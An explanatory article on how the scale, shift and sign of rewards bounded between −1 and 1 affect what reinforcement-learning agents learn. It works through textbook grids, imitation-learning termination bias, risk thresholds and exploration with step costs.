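# Reward signals bounded between −1 and 1: how the scale and asymmetry of good and bad feedback shape what artificial agents learn

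## What a bounded reward signal is and what its scale can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest numerical score. The agent receives scores for what it does but isn't shown the correct action. Over many attempts, a training procedure makes the actions that preceded high scores more frequent. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play board games, drive simulated cars and answer questions in ordinary language. In each project, someone has to decide what score each outcome gets, and a common choice is to keep all the scores between −1 and 1.

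That number is the *reward*. When it always lies between −1 and 1, and people read positive values as good, negative values as bad and zero as neutral, it can also be called a *valence signal*, after the psychologist's word for how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Using the term doesn't imply that the agent feels anything. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction about "reward": psychologists use the word for objects and events that an animal will come back for, whereas the rewards in a learning algorithm are abstract signals, and the algorithm works the same way wherever they come from.

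### The parts of a learning problem

In *Making a New Learning Environment*, a beginner's tutorial from the maker of the Unity game engine, the agent is a ball that must roll to a cube on a flat platform. At each decision, the agent receives eight numbers (the cube's position, the ball's position and the ball's speed in two directions) and picks two forces to push with. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cube and 0 for everything else, including rolling off the edge. Each run of the task, called an *episode*, ends when the ball reaches the cube, falls off or runs out of time.

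The agent's job is to collect as much reward as it can over the whole episode, so the quantity that matters is the *return*, the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The tutorial sets the discount factor γ to 0.99. The return is 1 if the ball reaches the cube on its first step, 0.61 if it does so on its fiftieth, and 0.37 on its hundredth. A quick success therefore has a higher return than a slow one, even without a time penalty.

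A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The *value* of a situation (or of an action in that situation) is the return the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy. Rewards come from the task, but the agent has to estimate values from experience, and most of the work of learning goes into those estimates. A standard way to improve them uses the *prediction error*, the difference between what the agent received and what it expected:

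error = reward + γ × (value of the next situation) − (value of the present one)

Suppose the ball rolls, without reward, from a spot with an estimated value of 0.50 to one with an estimated value of 0.60. The error is 0.99 × 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.094. The result is slightly better than expected, so the algorithm raises the estimate for the old spot by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.5094. A reward is large or small for learning only relative to what the agent expected, so a reward of 1 that it fully expected produces an error of zero and leaves the estimate unchanged.

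An agent has to balance repeating the best action it knows (*exploitation*), which uses what it has learned to get reward, with trying actions of unknown worth (*exploration*), which lets it find better ones. At the start, the tutorial's ball has received only zeros, so it has no basis for preferring any direction and must reach the cube by chance before its estimates can change.

### The usual encoding

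Most designers who work in the range from −1 to 1 generally give +1 (the *ceiling*) for reaching the goal, −1 (the *floor*) for catastrophe, and 0 (the *neutral zero*) for everything unremarkable. Many also add a *step cost*, a small negative reward for every action, so that delay lowers the agent's total reward.

The *Agents* page in the documentation for ML-Agents, Unity's toolkit for training agents inside its game engine, gives working examples of rewards between −1 and 1. In a small grid game, the agent receives +1 at the goal, −1 in a pit and nothing otherwise. Another agent must reach a goal square and receives −0.005 for each step and −1 for falling off the playing surface. A third balances a ball on its head and receives +0.1 for every step the ball stays up and −1 when it drops.

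Unity also advises keeping the total reward between one decision and the next in the range from −1 to 1, because values outside it can make training unstable. The toolkit adds up all rewards given between two decisions, so a designer who gives +0.8 for one thing and +0.7 for another can leave the range without noticing. For tasks that the agent should finish fast, Unity suggests a penalty of 0.05 per step, and for walking or running, a reward of about 0.1 for forward speed. It also warns that positive rewards often shape behaviour better than negative ones, and that too many negative rewards can keep an agent from learning anything useful. Unity presents this as practical advice and gives no measurements to support it.

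The rule on size exists mostly because of neural networks. A network estimates values with a large number of adjustable weights, and training changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error (the change is the *gradient*, scaled by the learning rate). A new network typically estimates every value as close to zero, so the first prediction error at the goal is about 1 if the reward is 1 and about 100 if the reward is 100. With the larger reward, the first changes to the weights are a hundred times as large. Because all situations share the same weights, changes that large can ruin the estimates for situations unrelated to the goal.

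Keeping rewards on a similar scale also helps engineers reuse settings between tasks. A learning rate and an amount of exploration that work on one task are more likely to work on the next if the reward for success is about 1 in both. Researchers who train the same agent design on many games have often gone further and clipped the scores, replacing every reward beyond a bound with the bound itself.

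So much for convention. What can the choice of numbers change, and what can't it?

### Multiplying every reward by the same number

Multiplying every reward in a task by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank. The return is a sum of rewards, so each policy's expected return is multiplied by that number too. If policy A has an expected return of 0.6 and policy B has 0.4, multiplying every reward by 10 changes the returns to 6 and 4. A negative multiplier would reverse the ranking. A designer whose rewards run from −500 to 500 can therefore divide them all by 500 without changing which policy the task defines as best.

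Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can, however, change how a learning algorithm behaves. A common way to explore is to choose actions randomly, in proportion to the exponential of each one's estimated value. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 for two actions, the agent picks the better one 55% of the time. If the rewards are multiplied by ten, the estimates become 6 and 4, and it picks the better one 88% of the time. The agent explores much less, even though its exploration setting is unchanged. Training methods that add a fixed bonus for randomness are also affected, because the bonus shrinks relative to the rewards. Scaling would not change the behavior of an agent that keeps its estimates in a simple lookup table, starts them all at exactly zero, and picks the top-rated action most of the time and a random one otherwise.

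Two sets of rewards within the range can also make the same policy best but differ in how fast an agent learns from them. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, tested this in a small textbook grid with a goal and a lava square. They drew about 10 million random sets of rewards, with each square's reward between −1 and 1. About 5,000 of these made the intended policy the best one. They then trained an agent on each of the 5,000 with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores an estimated value for every action in every situation and corrects it with prediction errors. After 10,000 steps, the runs differed widely in how often the agent's top-rated action had been the right one.

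An optimisation procedure then designed a new set of rewards. The usual encoding for this grid is −0.04 per step, +1 for the goal and −1 for lava, and the procedure chose −0.0223, +0.6119 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's top-rated action was the right one 88,364 times with the designed rewards and 83,666 times with the usual ones. This gain of about 5 percentage points comes from one tiny world, so it doesn't show that 0.61 is the right reward for reaching a goal in general. The designed set cuts the goal reward by 39% but keeps the lava penalty at −1, so it is not a rescaled copy of the usual one. The agent still learns the same behaviour, and learns it sooner.

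The procedure was designed partly to widen the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the second best, because when the gap is wide, small errors in the estimates don't change which action ranks first. Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies every gap by 10, so without a bound the procedure could have widened the gap indefinitely by scaling up the rewards. Because the rewards had to stay between −1 and 1, it had to improve their sizes relative to one another instead.

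### Adding the same number to every reward

Adding a constant such as 0.1 to every reward can change which behavior earns the highest total if the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts, because a longer episode collects the constant more times. If every episode has the same fixed length, the ranking of behaviors stays the same.

In an episode of T steps, a constant c added to every reward adds

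c + cγ + cγ² + … + cγ^(T−1) = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

to the return. Without discounting (γ = 1) the sum is simply cT. If T is the same whatever the agent does, every policy receives the same gift and the ranking stands. If the agent's actions affect T, policies that run longer receive more of it.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 can either reach a goal on its tenth step, which gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode, or wander until a time limit of 100 steps. All other rewards are 0, so the return is 0.82 for reaching the goal and 0 for wandering. Adding 0.1 to every reward raises the goal's reward to 1 and each ordinary step's to 0.1, which are still within the range. The return is now 1.78 for reaching the goal on the tenth step and 6.34 for wandering. An agent that learns this new task perfectly will therefore stay away from the goal for as long as possible.

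*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives a contrasting example, in which adding a constant to every reward changes which policies are best. An agent in a grid receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, so the best policy is the shortest route. If 1 is added to each reward, every step is worth 0 and all policies are equally good, including those that never reach the goal. A step penalty is itself a constant added to every step, so it can change which route is best.

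Some tasks, such as controlling a chemical plant, run indefinitely instead of in episodes. Researchers call them continuing tasks. T is then infinite for every policy, so the extra return is always c/(1 − γ) and the ranking of policies does not change. Singh and colleagues relied on this when they searched for good rewards for an agent that looks for food in boxes. They considered only rewards between −1 and 1, and argued that they lost little generality because one can always add a constant without changing the best behaviour. That is true of their task, which never resets, but would have been false for the wandering agent above.

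A shift in rewards can change how an agent learns even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. In the same food experiment, the simplest sensible rewards gave one number for having just eaten and another for being hungry. When the food supply was constant throughout the agent's life, the best values were 0.7 for having just eaten and −0.005 for being hungry. The agent's estimates all started near zero, so a slightly negative reward for hunger lowered the estimates for actions it had tried. Untried actions then looked better by comparison, which led the agent to explore efficiently. Rewards that set hunger at exactly 0 could not have this effect, and Singh and colleagues presume that this is why they did much worse than the best rewards the search found.

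Naik and colleagues measured the effect of larger shifts. One of their tasks, Catch, uses the usual encoding of +1 for catching a falling fruit, −1 for dropping one and 0 otherwise, and the game never ends. A standard Q-learning agent did well on it. When the researchers subtracted 2 from every reward, the same agent's performance varied a good deal with the discount factor, though the best way to play had not changed. In another task, an agent admits jobs to a group of servers or turns them away, and earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 for each job it admits. Adding −8, −4, 4 or 8 to all the rewards produced substantially different learning curves, even after the researchers subtracted the constant again to compare them fairly.

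By the formula, with γ = 0.99, a shift of −2 in the rewards moves every true value by −200. An agent whose estimates start at zero has to learn that −200 separately for each situation, and small errors as it learns can hide the differences between actions that it needs in order to choose. Naik and colleagues propose keeping a running average of the rewards and subtracting it from each new one. In their experiments, shifts then had almost no effect on learning. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) supports this finding for agents with neural networks. The subtraction could be combined with every algorithm tested and improved its performance, and the resulting agents were not sensitive to a constant offset. The method is suitable only for continuing tasks. In the grid where each step gives a reward of −1, subtracting the average would remove the incentive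 to finish quickly.

### Small rewards, large returns

It is easy to assume that an agent whose rewards stay between −1 and 1 deals only in small numbers. For some tasks that is so. The tutorial's ball can earn its +1 once, after which the episode ends, so no return can exceed 1. But if an agent can earn +1 at every step, the return can climb to

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The same holds below zero, down to −100. A time limit helps only so much: with 100 steps the most an agent can collect is still 63.4.

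The values an agent has to learn grow accordingly. In the job-admission task, Naik and colleagues recorded how large the learned values were late in training, both with the original rewards and with the average reward subtracted. Rewards in this task go up to 8, so the theoretical limits are eight times those in the second column.

| Discount factor γ | Largest return if no reward exceeds 1 | Learned values, rewards as given | Learned values, average subtracted |
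|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.78 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 12.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 26.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 267.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 |

When the discount factor γ is close to 1, most of the size of an agent's value estimates is useless for making decisions. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a loop of three situations, A, B and C, in which the step from A to B earns a reward of 3 and the other steps earn nothing. At γ = 0.99 the values are about 101, 99 and 100, so they share a constant of about 100 and differ by at most about 2. At γ = 0.8 the values are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92, which have nearly the same spread but average only about 5. A bound on the reward therefore provides less stability than it seems to, and the discount factor can matter as much as the bound.

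Summing rewards over many steps also changes the effective size of a penalty. Unity's ball-balancing agent receives 0.1 per step, so at γ = 0.99 never dropping the ball gives a discounted return of 10. Dropping it incurs the designer's penalty of 1 and forfeits the 10 in future reward, so halving the penalty would hardly matter. Per-step penalties that look negligible beside the floor of −1 can also add up to more than a single penalty of that size. With the same discount, the 0.05 per step that Unity suggests adds up to 3.2 over 100 steps, while the 0.005 in its own sample code adds up to 0.32.

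### When a risk is worth taking

The sizes of the ceiling and the floor also fix how much risk an agent should accept. Let a risky action pay g if it succeeds and −f if it fails, and let a safe alternative pay a for certain. If the chance of success is p, the risky action has an expected reward of pg − (1 − p)f. It beats the safe one when

pg − (1 − p)f > a

and, after collecting the terms in p, when

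p > (a + f)/(g + f).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. (The derivation assumes that the safe option pays less than success and more than failure; otherwise there is nothing to decide.)

Suppose a household robot has to fetch a wine glass from a high shelf. It gets +1 if it succeeds, −1 if it breaks the glass, and 0.2 if it calls a person to help. Trying and calling have the same expected reward when the probability of success is (0.2 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.6. A robot that succeeds 70% of the time expects 0.4 from trying, so it should try. One that succeeds 55% of the time expects only 0.1, so it should call. If the designer decides that a broken glass matters less and changes its reward to −0.25, the threshold drops to 0.45/1.25 = 0.36, and both robots should try.

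Multiplying g, f and a by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold. Adding a constant to all three doesn't change it either, because both options take one step, so the agent can't collect the constant more often. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between the outcomes matter. With rewards of +1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for the safe option, the threshold is one half, so the agent should gamble whenever success is more likely than failure. That threshold is too low if failure is a catastrophe. For the agent to act only when it is at least 99% sure of success, failure has to weigh 99 times as much as success. Since failure can't score below −1, the designer has to shrink the reward for success to about 0.01.

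The agent doesn't compute this threshold directly. Over many prediction errors, its estimate for the risky action drifts towards the average reward it has received, and the threshold results from comparing such averages. When failures are rare, the estimate takes longer to become accurate. If an action fails once in a hundred tries, an agent that has tried it 20 times has an 82% chance of having seen no failure. In that case, its estimate will be somewhere between its starting point and the full reward for success, unaffected by the penalty for failure.

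## A textbook grid with a goal, a pit and a cost per step

A standard classroom example of the usual encoding is a small grid in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the third edition's chapter *Making Complex Decisions*, they keep the goal at +1 and the pit at −1, vary the reward for all the other squares, and work out the best policy each time. The letters A, B and C below mark three squares where the choice is hardest.

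| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | | | | goal, +1 |
| Middle row | | wall | A | pit, −1 |
| Bottom row | start | | B | C |

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and the episode ends when it enters the goal or the pit. A move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that bumps into the wall or the edge stays where it is. Every ordinary square gives the same reward, R, which Russell and Norvig first set at −0.04. They don't discount future rewards, so an agent that reaches the goal after ten steps has a return of 1 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.6.

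If moves never slipped, the agent could reach the goal by going up, up, right, right, right. With slips, those five commands get it there only 33% of the time, so it needs a policy that specifies a move for every square it might land in. The best policy depends on R.

### How the best route changes with R

At R = −0.04 the best policy is cautious. From the starting square, the agent goes up and around the wall. Even at B, three moves from the goal, it turns back and takes the long way round, because the shortcut runs through A, where a sideways slip can land it in the pit.

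The choice between the two routes from B is close. With the slip probabilities included, the shortcut takes 4.1 moves on average and ends in the pit 12% of the time, for an average exit reward of 0.756. The long way takes 8.4 moves and ends in the pit 2.6% of the time, for an average of 0.948. The long way therefore gains 0.192 in exit reward but takes about 4.3 more moves, so it is better only if the cost per step is below 0.192/4.29, or about 0.045. At a cost of 0.04, the long way returns 0.611 and the shortcut returns 0.591.

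When R is between −0.4278 and −0.0850, the agent takes the shortest route to the goal and accepts the risk. At a cost of 0.1 per step, the longer route would add 0.43 in step costs for a gain of 0.19. The range ends at −0.0850 because, above that value, an agent in the square to the left of B does better to turn back. An agent at B itself should keep taking the risk until the cost per step drops to 0.045.

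When the reward per step is between −0.0221 and 0, the penalty for extra steps is so small that the agent takes no risk. At A it pushes left into the wall, because that way it can only stay put or slip up or down, never into the pit. It needs five tries on average to get away. At C it pushes down against the edge until it slips left, which takes ten tries on average. Moving left from C would be much quicker, but each try has a 10% chance of slipping up into the pit. Waiting is the better choice at A once the penalty per step is below about 0.027, but at C, where it takes longer, only below 0.0221.

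When R is below −1.6284, the agent generally heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the pit. From the start, the pit is four moves away and the goal is five, so the agent goes right along the bottom row and up into the pit. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) show square A as an exception, where the agent still heads for the goal, but this is true only when R is between about −1.65 and −1.6284. From A, reaching the pit takes 1.38 moves on average and reaching the goal takes 2.33. Heading for the goal gives an average exit reward 1.57 higher, but below about −1.65 the penalty for the extra 0.95 moves outweighs that gain.

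If R is above 0 and there is no discounting, the agent should never leave, because its return grows without limit, however small R is. Any move is then optimal in most squares, and the agent has to be careful only at A, at C and beside the goal. Discounting raises the threshold for R slightly. With γ = 0.99, staying forever gives a return of 100R, which exceeds the goal's +1 only if R is above 0.01.

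These ranges don't cover every value of R, and Russell and Norvig mention six other optimal policies for other values. All the thresholds are specific to this grid's layout and slip probabilities. Hahsler's *MDP* works through a version from a later edition, which applies the step cost to each move instead of each square, except the move into an exit. Every route then has one fewer step cost, so the value of the starting square rises from 0.705 to 0.745 and the best policy stays the same.

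### Why a bound on each reward doesn't prevent an early exit

Keeping rewards between −1 and 1 rules out a reward of −1.6284 per step, but it doesn't prevent an agent from jumping into the pit to save time. Even in this grid, an agent at C should step up into the pit once the penalty per step exceeds about 0.45, because the return it can expect from carrying on is then worse than −1. In larger worlds a much smaller penalty is enough, because it adds up over more steps.

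Suppose that moves never slip, the goal is n steps away, the pit is m steps away, and each step costs c. The return is 1 − cn for the goal and −1 − cm for the pit. The pit pays better when

−1 − cm > 1 − cn, that is, when c > 2/(n − m).

With a cost of 0.1 per step and the pit one step away, stepping into the pit gives a higher return than walking to the goal when the goal is more than 21 steps away. At 21 steps, the two returns are equal, since walking to the goal gives 1 − 2.1 = −1.1. Discounting at γ = 0.99 barely changes this threshold. The threshold rises to 51 steps with the textbook's cost of 0.04 and falls to 3 steps with a cost of 1, the most the bound allows.

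A designer can avoid this by keeping the step cost below 2 divided by the longest distance to the goal, but this works only for an agent that has learned to reach the goal. An agent that hasn't will either enter the pit or wander until time runs out. If the limit is T steps and the pit is m steps away, wandering gives a total reward of −cT and entering the pit gives −1 − cm, so the pit is better once the step cost c exceeds 1/(T − m). With a limit of 100 steps and the pit one step away, a step cost of just over 0.01 makes the pit the better choice.

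Something like this seems to have happened in a wolf-and-sheep game that went viral on the Chinese web in 2021. According to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of Jeff Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, the wolf received +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for hitting a rock and −0.1 for each second of delay. (Divided by ten, these become +1, −0.1 and −0.01.) After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the rock instead.

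The wolf lost 1 point by crashing at once, and more than that in any failed chase longer than ten seconds. A 20-second chase was better than crashing only if the wolf had more than a 10% chance of a catch, since at 10% the expected score was 10 × 0.1 − 2 = −1, the same as for crashing. One of the designers said that the main problem was too little training, and with more iterations the wolf learned to catch sheep. So crashing was probably the best option for a wolf that couldn't yet hunt, whereas in the grid with a very high cost per step, entering the pit is the best option even for a perfect agent. The account is second-hand, from a news article and a designer's video, and includes no catch rates.

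### Agents that linger or quit because of the sign of the reward

More careful evidence comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without a hand-written reward for the task. A second program, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward the more its actions look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive.

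*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that an agent tends to survive as long as possible if its rewards are always positive, and to end the episode if they are always negative. The paper's smallest example has two situations and a goal. The expert goes from the first situation to the second and then to the goal. An agent could instead return from the second to the first and repeat the first step before going to the goal. The step back earns about zero, because the expert never takes it, but the agent then collects the reward for the first step again. With the rewards the paper derives for a fully trained discriminator, about 0.30 for the first step and 0.48 for the last, and γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77 and the loop 1.06. The direct route would win only if the first reward were less than about 2% of the last, but here it is 63%.

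Another experiment tested how much an agent can learn from the sign of the reward alone. It fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information from the expert. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks quickly, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

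The sign can also differ between implementations of the same method. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks in which the agent can either end the episode or keep going until time runs out. Every reward is +1 in the first task, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in the second, so it should stop. Two implementations of a standard imitation algorithm matched the expert on the first task but did worse than random on the second. A third implementation had the opposite bias. Testing one implementation on only one task could therefore make its bias look like skill or incompetence.

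### The zero after the end

Both biases arise because most training software counts everything after the end of an episode as worth zero. Zero is worse than any positive reward, so an agent whose other rewards are all positive puts off the end, while one whose other rewards are all negative tries to reach it sooner. Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy for the same reason, because the constant isn't added to the zeros after the end.

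Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved a version of this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its world works. They define death as the point after which the agent perceives nothing and does nothing, and show that the agent behaves as if death gave a reward of 0 forever. With rewards from 0 to 1, it avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as some alternative has a value above zero. If the designer shifts the same rewards to run from −1 to 0, it chooses certain death whenever it can. The agent is a mathematical ideal that no program could implement, but the same reasoning applies to the grid and the robot arm.

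Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by no longer assuming zero reward after an episode ends. They added an explicit end situation, which the agent enters when an episode finishes and never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. Ending early then earns a high reward only if the expert's episodes also end early. With this change, the robot arm learned quickly from the same kind of human demonstrations.

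The largest test of this idea supports it. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. In five of these, episodes vary in length and longer ones go with better behaviour. On these five tasks, the always-positive reward did much better than the other rewards when there was no explicit end situation, which suggests that the agents were learning largely from the reward's sign. Adding the explicit end situation removed this advantage, and Orsini and colleagues call that addition crucial when episodes vary in length.

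Using a single end state is a problem when an episode can end in more than one way. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, point out that this state has only one reward, so an agent that falls into lava can collect the same final reward as one that reaches the goal. They propose the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when an action looks like the expert's and negative when it doesn't. An agent that moves in a loop then loses the reward it gains along the way, and one that exits early misses the reward for finishing properly. They compared the options in five small grids, of which the first two end only at the goal and the other three can also end in failure.

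| Reward | Empty room | Key and locked door | Red door among four | Red door, then blue | Goal and lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant negative, nothing learned | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Both signs | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

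The percentages are success rates over three training runs with 20 episodes each, so small differences mean little. The always-positive reward still clearly failed, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. The constant negative reward contains no information about the task, but agents trained with it solve the empty room every time because reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode early. The poor result for the learned end reward calls for more caution, because Jena and colleagues tested their own adaptation of Kostrikov's method with a different learning algorithm.

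Rewards of both signs don't fully solve the problem either. Jena and colleagues' proof assumes a perfect discriminator that gives exactly +R for an expert action and −R for any other. Kostrikov and colleagues had already noted that a real discriminator easily tells a beginner from an expert, so nearly all the rewards at the start of training are negative and agents learn to finish early. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, the two remedies worked well together. With the explicit end situation, the reward of both signs did best in every environment where the demonstrations came from a trained program, but the always-positive reward did better with human demonstrations.

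Later methods often set the value of the end directly. *LS-IQ* (2023) keeps the learned rewards between a minimum and a maximum. After an episode ends, it counts the maximum reward forever if the episode was an expert's and the minimum forever if it was the agent's own. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) covers ordinary reinforcement learning, where the designer writes the rewards and may not know about the hidden zero. It proposes setting a deliberately low value for what follows the end, whatever the signs of the rewards. This removes the incentive to quit but biases the agent towards lingering.

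Other researchers choose the sign to suit the task. Many robot manipulation tasks end only when the robot succeeds, so a negative reward at every step pushes it towards finishing. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes how positive learned rewards can lead robots to stay active and never complete such tasks. The solution it describes is to put an upper bound on the reward and subtract that bound, so that no reward is above zero. But the right sign can't replace a learned reward. In tests in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023), negative-only rewards were enough for a simulated robot arm to learn to lift an object, but not to fit a square nut onto a peg. Positive-only rewards were enough for the one-legged Hopper, but not for a two-legged walker.

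## Step costs and exploration in a corridor and on a hidden path

In the textbook grid, the step cost changed which route was best. A corridor with the goal at one end has only one sensible route, whatever the step cost. If two sets of rewards lead to different results there, the difference must come from how the agent learns.

By the early 1990s, researchers had concluded that an agent with no prior knowledge could often need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of situations to reach a goal. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) showed that a simple change to the task or to the starting estimates removes the problem. As Sowerby and colleagues summarise the result, a Q-learning agent whose estimates start at zero can need exponential time if it gets +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. If it gets −1 for every step instead, it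 needs at most on the order of |A||S|² steps, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of situations.

An agent that has received only zeros moves at random. In a plain corridor of 60 squares, a random walk takes 3,540 steps on average to reach the far end, which is slow but not exponential. The time becomes exponential when a mistake undoes a lot of progress. If every wrong move sends the agent back to the first square, it has to choose correctly 59 times in a row, which by chance takes about 2⁶⁰ steps, or a billion billion. With −1 per step, the agent needs at most a modest multiple of |A||S|² steps, and |A||S|² is only 7,200 here.

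### Four squares by hand

Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, use a version of Q-learning simple enough to follow on paper. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. It then replaces that estimate with −1 plus the best estimate available in the next square. (The learning rate is 1, and the discount factor is 1 here too.)

A corridor has four squares, with the goal in square 4. All estimates start at 0, a move left from square 1 hits the wall, and the agent breaks every tie by moving left, away from the goal.

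| Move | Square | Action | New estimate for that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | left, into the wall | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 2 | 1 | right | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 3 | 2 | left | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 4 | 1 | left, into the wall | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 5 | 1 | right | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 6 | 2 | right | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 7 | 3 | left | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 8 | 2 | right | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 9 | 3 | right, to the goal | −1 + 0 = −1 |

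At move 6 the agent goes right from square 2 for the first time, because its estimate for going left has dropped to −2 while its estimate for going right is still at its starting value of 0. The same happens in every new square, so each extra square adds three moves. Under this tie rule, a 60-square corridor takes 177 moves, compared with 3,540 for the random walk.

The agent hasn't finished learning when it first reaches the goal. Its second episode takes the minimum of three moves, but by the end its estimates for going right have fallen to the same level as some of its estimates for going left, and the third episode takes seven moves. Every episode from the fourth on takes three. The estimates for going right are then −3, −2 and −1, the negatives of the distances to the goal.

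With +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, every update before the first success leaves the estimates at 0. The first success changes only the estimate for the last move, and the information then spreads back one square per episode. If the agent breaks ties at random, the first three episodes take 12, 7 and 4 moves on average, and later ones take 3. The delay is small in a four-square corridor, but the average length of the first episode grows quadratically with the corridor's length.

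Step costs don't make exploration as efficient as possible. Koenig and Simmons allow as many actions in each square as there are squares, so with n squares the bound becomes n³. They show that any method that starts with no information about what its actions do can need about n³/6 steps in the worst layout. An agent that also builds a map can still do far better in some layouts. In one family of layouts, by their formulas, Q-learning can need 13,485 steps to reach the goal among 61 squares, while an agent that explores in the same order but uses its map to take shortcuts needs at most 1,484. The step cost guides the agent's choice of which action to try next in its current square, but doesn't give it a quick route to an untried action elsewhere.

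### Starting values that are too high

Every true value in the corridor is negative, so an agent whose estimates start at zero is too optimistic at first. The first time it tries each action, the result is worse than it estimated. A designer can get the same effect without a step cost by raising the starting estimates. Koenig and Simmons (1996) prove in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that either method makes the problem tractable.

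Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, work out where "too high" begins. If an ordinary step gives a reward r, an agent that never reached the goal would earn r/(1 − γ) in total. Call this amount V. The first update of an estimate that starts at Q, with learning rate α, changes it to

Q + α(1 − γ)(V − Q).

If the initial Q is above V, an action's estimate falls once the agent tries it, so untried actions look better. If Q equals V, the estimates don't change and the agent wanders at random. If Q is below V, actions look better once tried, so the agent keeps repeating them, which the paper calls "moving round in circles". With γ = 0.9, a reward of −1 per step gives a V of −10, so starting Q at zero is optimistic. A reward of +0.1 per step gives a V of +1, so starting at zero is pessimistic.

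Matignon and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse in a 20 × 20 maze, with +1 at the cheese and 0 elsewhere, so V was 0. With starting values above zero, the mouse reached the cheese sooner in the first trials, but after some trials it took longer routes than a mouse whose values started at zero, because it was still checking corners it hadn't fully explored. They published no results for starting values below zero, because the mouse took too long to find the cheese.

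Optimistic starting values and step costs are closely related, and the link runs through a technique called reward shaping, in which the designer adds extra rewards to guide the agent. Extra rewards can easily change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that one form is safe. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

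γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

to the reward for each step. Over an episode, these terms cancel in pairs. If the potential at the end is zero, all that remains is −Φ of the starting situation, which is the same whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies can't change. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent*, then related this kind of shaping to the starting estimates. An agent that gets the shaping terms and starts at zero has exactly the same prediction errors as one that gets no shaping and starts at Φ(s), so given the same experience they learn in step with each other.

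Suppose every square of the corridor has a potential of 1, except the goal, which has 0. With γ = 0.95, the shaping term is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 for an ordinary step and −1 for the step into the goal. The plain reward is +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so the total is −0.05 for an ordinary step and 0 for the step into the goal. An agent with a step cost of 0.05 whose value estimates start at zero therefore behaves just like an agent with the plain goal reward whose estimates start at 1, the highest return the corridor can give.

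Shaping that doesn't have this form can harm learning. Matignon and colleagues also describe a maze in which a reward equal to minus the squared distance to the cheese drew the mouse into dead ends near the cheese. After a few trials, the mouse seldom got out. They concluded that it is safer to put such hints into the starting values, which experience eventually overwrites.

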